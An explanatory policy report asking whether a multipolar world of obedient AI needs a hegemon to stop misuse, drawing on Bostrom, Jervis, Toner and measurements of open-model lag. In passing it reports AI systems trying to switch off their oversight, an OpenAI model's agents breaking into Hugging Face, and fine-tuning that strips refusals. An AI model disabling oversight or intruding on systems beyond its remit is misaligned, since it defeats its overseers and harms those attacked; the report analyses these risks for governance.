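# Whether defense against misuse in a multipolar world of aligned AI requires a hegemon

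## The question and the terms it uses

Suppose many states, companies and private groups own AI systems that reliably do what their owners want. Some owners will want to do great harm, and their systems will help them. The question is whether stopping those owners requires a single dominant power, or whether a group of powers, mutual deterrence or widely shared defensive technology could be enough. Much research on AI safety concerns the separate possibility that a powerful AI system will pursue aims its makers never intended, and preventing that would not prevent deliberate misuse.

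An *intent-aligned* AI reliably tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not the operator's aims are good. *Misuse* means deliberate harm that people do with AI that obeys them, as opposed to harm from AI that pursues its own aims.

### Why obedient AI leaves misuse unsolved

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. This technical sense is narrower than the one people sometimes use, which covers everything that would make AI good for the world. A system that is aligned in the narrower sense can still make mistakes or help someone commit a massacre.

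Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. They call the people whose goals an AGI shares its "alignment target", which could be one company's staff, one government or all of humanity. An AGI gives no weight to the aims of people outside its target, so nothing in its goals limits how badly those people may fare. They reason that anyone who accepts that a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity should also accept that a group controlling an aligned one could do so. Wider access does not by itself remove the danger, because anyone with access could try to disempower humanity.

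Better alignment can even widen the range of possible misuse. The two philosophers use "static alignment" for an AI system that shares its owner's goals today but may drift away from them later. An owner with such a system could lose control of it halfway through a long plan. Under dynamic alignment, the system continues to share the owner's goals as they change, which makes more elaborate schemes possible.

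One way out would be to make the alignment target broad enough to include every being whose interests count morally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that this defeats the argument conceptually. In practice, however, the training methods that align a system to everyone also allow whoever holds its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to align it to themselves. A small amount of further training can override a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in 2025 that no leading company had succeeded in preventing misuse of its models. That evidence comes from language models, and companies may yet find better safeguards for stronger systems. But safeguards against misuse by customers would not constrain a state or firm that builds a system for its own use.

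The question assumes that AI is aligned, which developers have not yet achieved. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite studies in which leading AI systems tried to switch off their oversight mechanisms. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a post from August 2026, discusses a more recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Two kinds of threat

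In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes an attack by a great power on its rivals from mass killing by a handful of people, two threats that discussions of misuse often confuse. He writes about technology that could devastate the civilization that invents it, and defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade.

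Bostrom calls mass killing by individuals or small groups a Type-1 vulnerability. He illustrates it with an alternative history in which almost anyone could destroy a city, because a nuclear bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to do this, but the danger comes from what he calls "the apocalyptic residual", the people who would act to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Punishment does not deter them, even if the police catch every culprit.

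A Type-2a vulnerability arises when powerful actors have both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to use it. An example is a hypothetical Cold War in which each superpower can track the other's missile submarines but neither can reliably detect a launch. Whichever struck first would destroy the other and survive relatively unharmed. The threat requires only two governments, and their leaders need no strange motives, because each has a reason to strike first if it fears the other will. Bostrom names artificial intelligence, biological weapons and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might create such a situation.

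Bostrom's remedies for the two threats also differ. His remedy for small groups is preventive policing, in which a state watches its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. His remedy for a first strike by a great power is global governance, a dependable way of holding states to agreements even when their vital interests are at stake. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Bostrom finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic surveillance would worsen conflict between states or reduce it.

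The two problems overlap if a single person anywhere could start a pandemic that kills billions. A state that declined to monitor its citizens would then endanger everyone else, and Bostrom thinks other states would have grounds to complain. For the complaint to have any effect, someone must be able to overrule the reluctant state. Much of the case for a hegemon depends on whether protection against dangerous individuals really requires this power over governments.

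His classification also covers pure accidents and harms that build up from many small acts, such as pollution, but neither counts as misuse here. The conquest of humanity that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear fits the classification less well, since an owner could subjugate the world without killing many people. It most resembles the great-power threat, because the attacker is strong and may be motivated by ordinary ambition.

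### Hegemons, singletons and the balance between attack and defense

The encyclopedia entry *Hegemon and Hegemony* defines a hegemon as a country whose wealth, political influence and military strength let it set the rules of international affairs and enforce them on other countries. Unlike an empire, which governs its subjects formally, a hegemon controls other countries informally and more loosely. The entry's example is the influence of the United States on world affairs in the twentieth century. In the debate about AI, the hegemon might also be a company or an AI system, so this report uses the word for any single actor strong enough to set rules for all others and enforce them, while the others keep some independence.

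*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. This is a stricter condition than hegemony, since a hegemon can decline and a rival can replace it.

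The concept is also broader in one respect, because a singleton need not be a ruler in the usual sense. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task). He also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favor one another, provided that it coordinates behavior globally. All singletons can solve global coordination problems. A binding agreement among all states might therefore qualify even if no state dominated the rest, so proving that the world needs a singleton would not prove that it needs a hegemon.

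In a multipolar world, several independent actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Scholars of international relations usually count states and call a world multipolar when it has three or more centers of power. People debating AI also count companies and other groups. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained one reason such a world may not last in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization with a podcast. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays constant, so an AI twice as capable as its rival is still twice as capable after both have doubled. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case he described is a sudden leap, in which whoever finds some decisive improvement uses it to find all the others before anyone else can.

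The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or survive the attack. A technology, or a world, is offense-dominant if attack takes far fewer resources than defense, and defense-dominant if the reverse is true. The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery is an extreme example of offense dominance, since a few dollars' worth of parts could destroy a city that no affordable measure would protect. The balance may differ between computer networks and disease, and it can shift as technology develops.

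### Four ways to organize defense

The rule of *one dominant power* means that a hegemon watches for dangerous projects everywhere and stops them, by force if necessary. Bostrom notes that one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everybody else in a dire emergency would, in theory, be enough to stabilize a vulnerable world. Writers on AI discuss a quicker route, the *pivotal act*, in which the first holder of powerful AI takes a one-off action that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI.

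A *small enforcing group* would be a few leading powers that do similar work jointly, agreeing on rules for AI, inspecting one another and compelling outsiders to comply. This might feel much like hegemony to a country outside the group. But if one member tried to take over, the others could still resist, and each member could also block the others.

*Mutual deterrence among many* needs no enforcer. Each actor refrains from attack because it expects to lose more than it would gain. The usual model is the nuclear standoff. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, so either could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Missile submarines made this capability much more secure, because an attacker was unlikely to find them all. This kind of deterrence works on attackers who have something to lose and whom the victim can identify.

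*Widely distributed defense* aims to make attacks fail, whoever launches them. Many people and institutions would hold protective technology such as secure software, air filters and early detection of new diseases. Clean air in a building, for example, protects its occupants from an engineered virus even if nobody learns who released it. Buterin calls the deliberate effort to speed up protective technologies *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc.

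These arrangements can coexist. A treaty among the leading powers could restrict the most advanced computer chips while each country hardened its own networks and hospitals. Strong defenses also support deterrence, since an attacker has less to gain from an attack that will probably fail.

### How the dispute developed

Bostrom published informal remarks on the singleton in 2002 and a note on the idea in a philosophy journal in 2006. In the note, he discussed the long-run future of humanity and counted AI as one of several technologies that could give someone a decisive lead. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He wrote that a good singleton could prevent arms races and other coordination failures, but a bad one would ruin a whole civilization, with no better-run neighbor to overtake it or serve as a model for reform.

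*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gave a more specific reason for the idea. The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. Bostrom considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He did not take an overall position on whether the benefits of mass surveillance and stronger global governance outweigh their dangers.

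By 2024, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people debate the risks of AI, had applied this worry to AI systems that obey their owners. They asked what would happen if nobody used the first such systems to stop the rest, and the number of owners kept rising until one of them decided to attack before the others did.

The next stage began with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025. In it, superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and humanity's survival depends on whether the leading systems are benevolent. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) rejected the assumption that the only path forward is to build one aligned AI hegemon and help it win the race. He wanted defense to focus more on protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less on hunting down attackers. Much of his essay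 deals with a leading AI that turns against humanity rather than with misuse, but his claims about how far ordinary defenders can protect themselves apply to both. He called these claims speculative.

People who think a hegemon is necessary argue that, as powerful AI spreads, someone will eventually carry out a catastrophic attack. They say that only a power able to keep the means of such an attack from everyone else can prevent this. Their opponents argue that AI can strengthen defenders as well as attackers, enough to make attacks fail or seem not worth attempting. They also consider a hegemon dangerous, because the rest of the world could not resist it if it went wrong.

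In his replies to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that a single AI hegemon is not the only path, but he fits neither camp because he also thinks that offense generally beats defense with AI. He wants international coordination to govern the development of AGI, and allows that this would be "one hegemon" only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one.

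## How many actors could cause a catastrophe, and how soon

### Why a few attackers may be enough

The case for a hegemon starts from the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. If enough people are able to devastate the world, one of them eventually will, even if nearly everyone else is peaceful. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black ball only by luck.

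Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, in which a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery, shows why ordinary precautions might fail. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had realized such a bomb would work. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. The US government could have closed every physics department, but some of the displaced researchers would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating the materials would have been no easier, since they are everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors give up glass and electricity and live with constant police raids and on-the-spot executions.

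A weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous if each use does more damage. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because a single success would be enough. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

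He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Their motives could include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity.

Bostrom lists four ways to make a vulnerable world safe:

1. restrict technological development;
2. change people's motives, so that the population no longer includes would-be destroyers;
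3. establish extremely effective preventive policing;
4. establish effective global governance.

He expects little from the first two. Halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Governments and researchers could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, but if protective technologies remain much harder to invent than destructive ones, this only delays the danger.

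Changing motives does little to reduce the risk from small groups. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce it by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many willing attackers a future technology would require, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the required number lies between the old size and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities span four powers of ten, the chance of this is about 0.3 divided by 4, or 7.5 percent.

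That leaves policing and global governance, the two kinds of control that the "semi-anarchic default condition" lacks.

### Objections to the surveillance remedy

To show what preventive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software would interpret the recordings and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or dispatch the police. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

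Bostrom raises many of the objections himself. Such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government with these powers might adopt a harmful ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative. Authorities who built the system but left it switched off would still have created what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As one safeguard, he suggests requiring the consent of several independent parties before the system can operate. He also warns against waiting for proof of danger, because the system would take many years to build and warning of a catastrophe might come only hours or days ahead.

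Others doubt that control on this scale would work. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could begin by watching large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective every year, and she expects the same of any long-term attempt to keep a given AI capability out of the wrong hands.

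Real nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI models. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, enforcing nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was still somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. An AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Training a leading model requires thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can count, but running a copy takes far fewer.

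These objections weigh less if the alternative is the loss of civilization, and Bostrom argues that people would accept much harsher measures after losing a few cities. So it matters how large the risk is and what else could reduce it.

### A rough formula for the risk

The following formula is this report's own simplification and does not come from the literature:

yearly risk ≈ N × q × s

N is the number of actors able to attempt a catastrophic attack, q is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. When the product Nqs is small, it approximates the yearly chance of catastrophe. If all actors behave independently, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − qs)^N. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured q or s for such attacks.

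| Capable actors (N) | Yearly chance that each one tries (q) | Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The first row uses nine actors, the number of states with nuclear weapons. A yearly risk of 0.9 percent adds up to 36 percent over fifty years. In the second row, each actor is ten times less likely to attack, but there is still an average of one successful attack a year. The chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

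To bring the second case down to 0.1 percent, defenders must stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. Three independent layers of defense that each stop 90 percent would be enough, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If someone first cuts N to 100, one such layer is enough. Limiting who has the capability is attractive in practice because the remaining defenses can be much less effective.

The value of q for states is very uncertain. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war. If the risk was constant over the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb to the end of the Cold War, it was at least 1.6 percent a year for the two actors together, eight times what the table assumes. But some of that risk came from accidents, and Bostrom also cites scholars who think the danger was always very low.

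For individuals, 0.01 percent a year may be too high. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, 10,000 people chosen at random would probably include none. The second row therefore describes a group with a higher proportion of dangerous actors than the general public, such as terrorist organizations that deliberately seek the capability or firms and states with something to gain. If access spread to random members of the public instead, N would have to reach about a million for the group to include one such person on average.

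The formula fails for several reasons, one of which is that layers of defense may fail together. If one attacker in a hundred is skilled enough to evade all three layers, s cannot fall below 0.01, and the yearly risk in the third row is about 1 percent rather than 0.1 percent. In the worst case, anyone who gets past the first layer also gets past the other two, so those two add no protection and the risk is nearly 10 percent.

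Another is that attackers copy one another. Bostrom expects that many more people will think of destroying a city after somebody has done it. A successful attack also shows others what works, so q and s could rise together. Defenders learn from attacks too, which counteracts this effect, but they would learn too late if the first attack killed billions.

The formula also assumes that one success is a catastrophe. With easy nukes, N × q × s would instead give the expected number of ruined cities each year, and civilization might survive losing a few. Actors are also hard to count, because military officers may be physically able to launch weapons that only their government is supposed to control. According to Bostrom, the plotters in the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

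The four ways of organizing defense affect the formula differently. A hegemon mainly reduces N, by keeping dangerous capabilities from everyone else, and can also reduce s by intercepting attacks. The hegemon itself still counts toward N, and the formula leaves out the harm it might do as a ruler. A small enforcing group can do the same to outsiders, but every member counts toward N. Mutual deterrence lowers q among actors who have something to lose, but does little to deter apocalyptic ones. Widely distributed defense lowers s, though it may raise N if the tools it spreads also help attackers. Surveillance can also backfire if it drives some of the people being watched to violence.

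### Cheaper computing widens access

How fast N grows depends partly on the cost of training an AI model with a given ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this cost with the equation p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on compute (the computing operations used in training) and p is the performance of the resulting model. The function f_h gives the number of operations that the money buys, which grows as chips improve. The function f_a gives the performance that those operations produce, which grows as programmers find better algorithms.

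Both improvements have been rapid. In 2017, training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000. In 2021 it cost $5, so the price halved about every six months. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. By 2022 another company, Mosaic, said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight.

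Pilz and colleagues divide the consequences into two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance requires less money over time, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance over time, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead even as others reach what used to be the best performance. The biggest spenders have also been increasing their budgets, which extends their lead.

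A dangerous capability would therefore tend to appear first in the models of a few large developers. Companies with moderate budgets would reach it next, then research groups and individuals. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the capability's discovery and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors a critical period, during which governments can question the developers and prepare defenses.

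The order is not guaranteed. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability until after they have released the model. Some specialized models also take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a thousandth as much as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. The leaders may also reach a ceiling beyond which better performance brings no practical benefit, and the access effect would then let smaller developers catch up.

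Most attackers, however, do not need to train their own model. If a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, many people can gain a capability that only one company could afford to create.

### How far open models trail the leaders

*Diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They take a leading open model's score and count how many months earlier a closed model first scored as well.

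Open models used to lag further behind closed ones. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, they took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) on a test called WeirdML. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open model trained to reason at length before answering, came only four months after OpenAI's closed equivalent, o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

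More recent estimates put the average gap at a few months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts it at about three months for October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the gap had averaged four months since January on its index of general capability. In index points, the gap was 8, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

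General scores may be a poor measure of the skills an attacker needs, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' cyberattack skills directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as the leading closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. In tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

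The gap may have stopped shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's index of cyber skills, lagged by 6 to 7 months. Because the two organizations use different tests, the difference between their figures does not show that open models have fallen further behind.

The published lags may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so an apparent lag of four months might be closer to eight. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured a lag of only 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 but noted that the best closed model at the time was considerably more capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattack than the strongest closed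 American models.

Past lags may not predict the next one either. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has recorded, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its results do not show whether open models will make similar jumps, and it declined to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

Cost does little to stop an attacker once a model's weights are public. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, and at $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

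These figures suggest a rough timetable for N. At first, only a few organizations have a new AI capability: the developer, perhaps a rival or two, and whoever steals the weights. Three to ten months later, anyone who can rent the necessary hardware may have a similar one. After about a year, a model with that capability may run on a home computer, and millions of people could have access to it.

That is an upper limit for N, because causing a catastrophe usually takes more than access to a model. Someone who wants to release a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and some skill with them. Leading developers could also stop publishing weights. Access would then spread as training became cheaper, over years instead of months.

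### Whether a few months are enough

Toner proposes using the interval as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She was answering people who want to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading at all. She accepts their premises that AI could make massive attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society cannot yet reliably prevent them. But she distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can monitor the most advanced projects because they remain huge and expensive, whereas a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice to engineer smallpox, becomes cheaper and harder to contain each year.

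She therefore wants the buffer used to build resilience. Operators of power grids and other vital systems would fix their security, and software companies would use the best AI models to improve defensive products before attackers had comparable models. Health authorities would stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring, while companies that make DNA to order would screen their customers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same general argument, that limiting who has a capability becomes less practical as developers multiply, so society should also reduce the harm that a given level of diffusion causes. Under both proposals, N in the formula would still rise, but society would try to lower s.

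Toner would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangers earlier, so that it can start before the capability exists, and by delaying the release of open models that match the frontier. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. She admits that a buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years.

A few months can be enough to find and fix software flaws, but the fixes must also reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Institutions adapt more slowly than software companies, and many biological defenses take longer still. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, says that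 a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Open models can also help defenders. According to the same article, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

The formula shows how delay raises the risk. Suppose that a capability reaches the 10,000 actors in the earlier example six months after it first appears, and that the full set of three defenses takes two years to build. For eighteen months no defense is in place, and the chance of at least one successful attack in that time is 78 percent. If defenders put one layer that stops 90 percent of attempts in place within the first six months, the chance falls to 14 percent. If they also foresee the danger and start building a year before the capability appears, it falls to about 5 percent. A quick, incomplete defense therefore reduces the risk greatly,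 but even a 5 percent chance would be alarming if it recurred with every new capability.

A hegemon would face the same time limit. Bostrom points out that disputes among states can hold up an agreement for decades, and that a worldwide surveillance system would take years to make reliable. If a dangerous capability spreads within a year, whoever wants to contain it must already have a way to enforce containment. Even an already dominant power could not recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

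Defenders have one lasting advantage if the leading developers are on their side. Pilz and colleagues expect these developers to have better models than most attackers and enough computing power to run many more copies. The advantage is largest against individuals and smaller against a wealthy state whose models are nearly as good. It may also matter little in biology, where even an excellent model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. When a capability favors attackers this strongly, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare restrictions before it spreads.

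## What the offense-defense balance is, and when rivalry without a ruler is stable

### The security dilemma

States lived beside armed rivals, with no ruler above them, long before AI. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is a classic account of when they can do so safely. The dilemma is that the steps a state takes to make itself safer usually make other states less safe. Britain depended on imports, so it needed a navy that could prevent a blockade, but a navy that strong could threaten any other country with valuable trade. Two governments that want peace can therefore end up in an arms race or a war.

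Jervis argued that the security dilemma can be severe or nearly absent, depending on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether the weapons that protect a state differ from those it would need to attack another.

Offense has the advantage, in his sense, when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This balance affects arms races by changing how much a state must spend to keep up with a rival. Suppose a state needs only 50 cents of defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the rival adds $100 million, the state can respond with $50 million, the rival needs at most $25 million in return, and the race dies out. If each dollar took $1.50 to offset, the responses would grow from $150 million to $225 million and keep growing.

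The balance also affects how governments behave in a crisis. If the side that strikes first usually wins, each side may attack because it fears that the other is about to. If defense is stronger, a government that fears an attack can prepare to defend itself without threatening anyone.

Beliefs about the balance can be wrong. Bismarck's wars had been quick, cheap and decisive, and before 1914 most European leaders expected the next war to be the same. They formed alliances in advance, spent heavily on arms and felt they had to mobilize first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, though war might have broken out anyway.

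The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fort with fixed guns cannot invade anybody, so a country that relies on forts protects itself without alarming its neighbors. It also shows them that it is peaceful, and they get some warning if it starts to buy tanks. But many weapons are ambiguous. Antiaircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops.

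Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look the same** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The security dilemma remains, but states can often all be safe enough. Most of history resembles this. |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have little reason to buy offensive weapons. |

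Much AI software belongs in the top row. A system that finds flaws in computer programs helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to break in, and an inspector who counts the chips in a data center cannot tell which the owner intends. Air filters and stockpiled masks are closer to the bottom row because nobody can attack with them, but they are not entirely reassuring, since someone planning to release a virus would also want them for protection.

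Jervis accepted that no defense against nuclear weapons works, but he considered a secure second-strike capability on both sides equivalent to a defensive advantage, because each side can maintain one fairly cheaply and neither gains by striking first. By this reasoning, a shield that protected only one side's cities from missiles would favor offense, because that side could attack without fear of retaliation. So a defensive technology can make rivalry less stable if only one power has it, though it might make rivalry safer if every power does.

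### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Jervis's definition compares how easy two tasks are but does not give a unit of measurement. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) proposed dividing the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need to spend $30 billion, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio favors defense but does not guarantee safety, because a rival with ten times the defender's budget could still afford the attack.

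For AI misuse, the ratio has to be defined for some goal other than taking territory. The attacker might want to steal files, shut down a power grid or kill a million people, and the ratio could be different for each. A claim that AI favors offense is incomplete unless it specifies what the attacker is trying to do and what the defender must protect.

Critics said that the theory had no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics exaggerated the difficulty of measurement. Jervis's article contains an example that supports the critics, in which the prices of weapons were known but did not settle how the weapons would perform in battle. After the 1973 war, early analyses suggested that antitank missiles had restored the advantage of defense. A missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about $500,000, so a defender could buy 25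 missiles for the price of one tank. Further study of the war cast doubt on the early analyses, and Jervis concluded that no firm judgment was possible.

A technology that favors defense helps only if the defender uses it well. In the recent *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda use four indicators derived from Glaser and Kaufmann's work to assess whether drones would help Taiwan resist a Chinese attack. They argue that drones could increase the attacker's losses and complicate its supply lines, but that this advantage depends on whether Taiwan buys drones economically, can keep producing them and adapts its military doctrine.

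Another objection is that the balance matters less than the theory implies, even where analysts agree about it. The political scientist Keir Lieber has argued that changes in military technology explain war and peace much less well than political aims do. In his essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, doubts that the balance moves much. If he is right, people who expect AI to make attack much easier than defense need to explain why AI is different from earlier technologies.

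Defenders of the theory can cite the historian John Nef, whom Jervis quotes, on several long swings in the balance. Fortresses became stronger from the twelfth century to the late thirteenth, firearms made old fortresses useless at the end of the fifteenth, and defense regained much of its lost advantage after about 1660. Stephen Van Evera, who defends the hypothesis that war is more likely when conquest is easy, considers it urgent to control *illusions* of offense dominance. On his view, the theory can matter even when the actual balance has not changed, because governments act on what they believe. A widespread but false belief that AI favors attack could push states toward striking first.

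Tabarrok's claim is also weaker evidence about individuals than about states. When two armies adopt the same new weapon, their gains may cancel out. But a technology that lets five people do what once took an army changes who can attack, and the history of wars between armies contains few such cases. His doubt is still a reasonable starting point for ordinary military rivalry, where claims of a large shift need specific evidence.

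### Decisiveness, or how much a small advantage is worth

Economists who model conflict usually treat the balance as one quantity among several. For example, in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) varies the balance in a model where states also value the present more than the future. In an older model, the economist Jack Hirshleifer emphasized a different quantity, decisiveness, which is the degree to which a small advantage in fighting strength produces a large advantage in the outcome.

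In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include struggles among states, gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, and fights between male elephant seals. He argued that anarchy is a spontaneous order, distinct from chaos. Each contestant divides its effort between using the resources it has and fighting to keep them or take more.

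Hirshleifer found that this order lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and each contestant has enough income to survive. Otherwise anarchy breaks down into either a formless condition he calls "amorphy" or a more organized system such as hierarchy. Rule by a hegemon would be one form of hierarchy, so his result gives one account of when a hegemon will emerge, whether or not anyone thinks the world needs one.

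A common way to express decisiveness is the equation

p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m

Here F₁ and F₂ are the fighting efforts of two rivals, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the contested resources they win, and m is decisiveness. If one side fights with twice the other's effort and m is 1, it wins twice as much, or 67 percent of the total. If m is 3, it wins eight times as much, or 89 percent.

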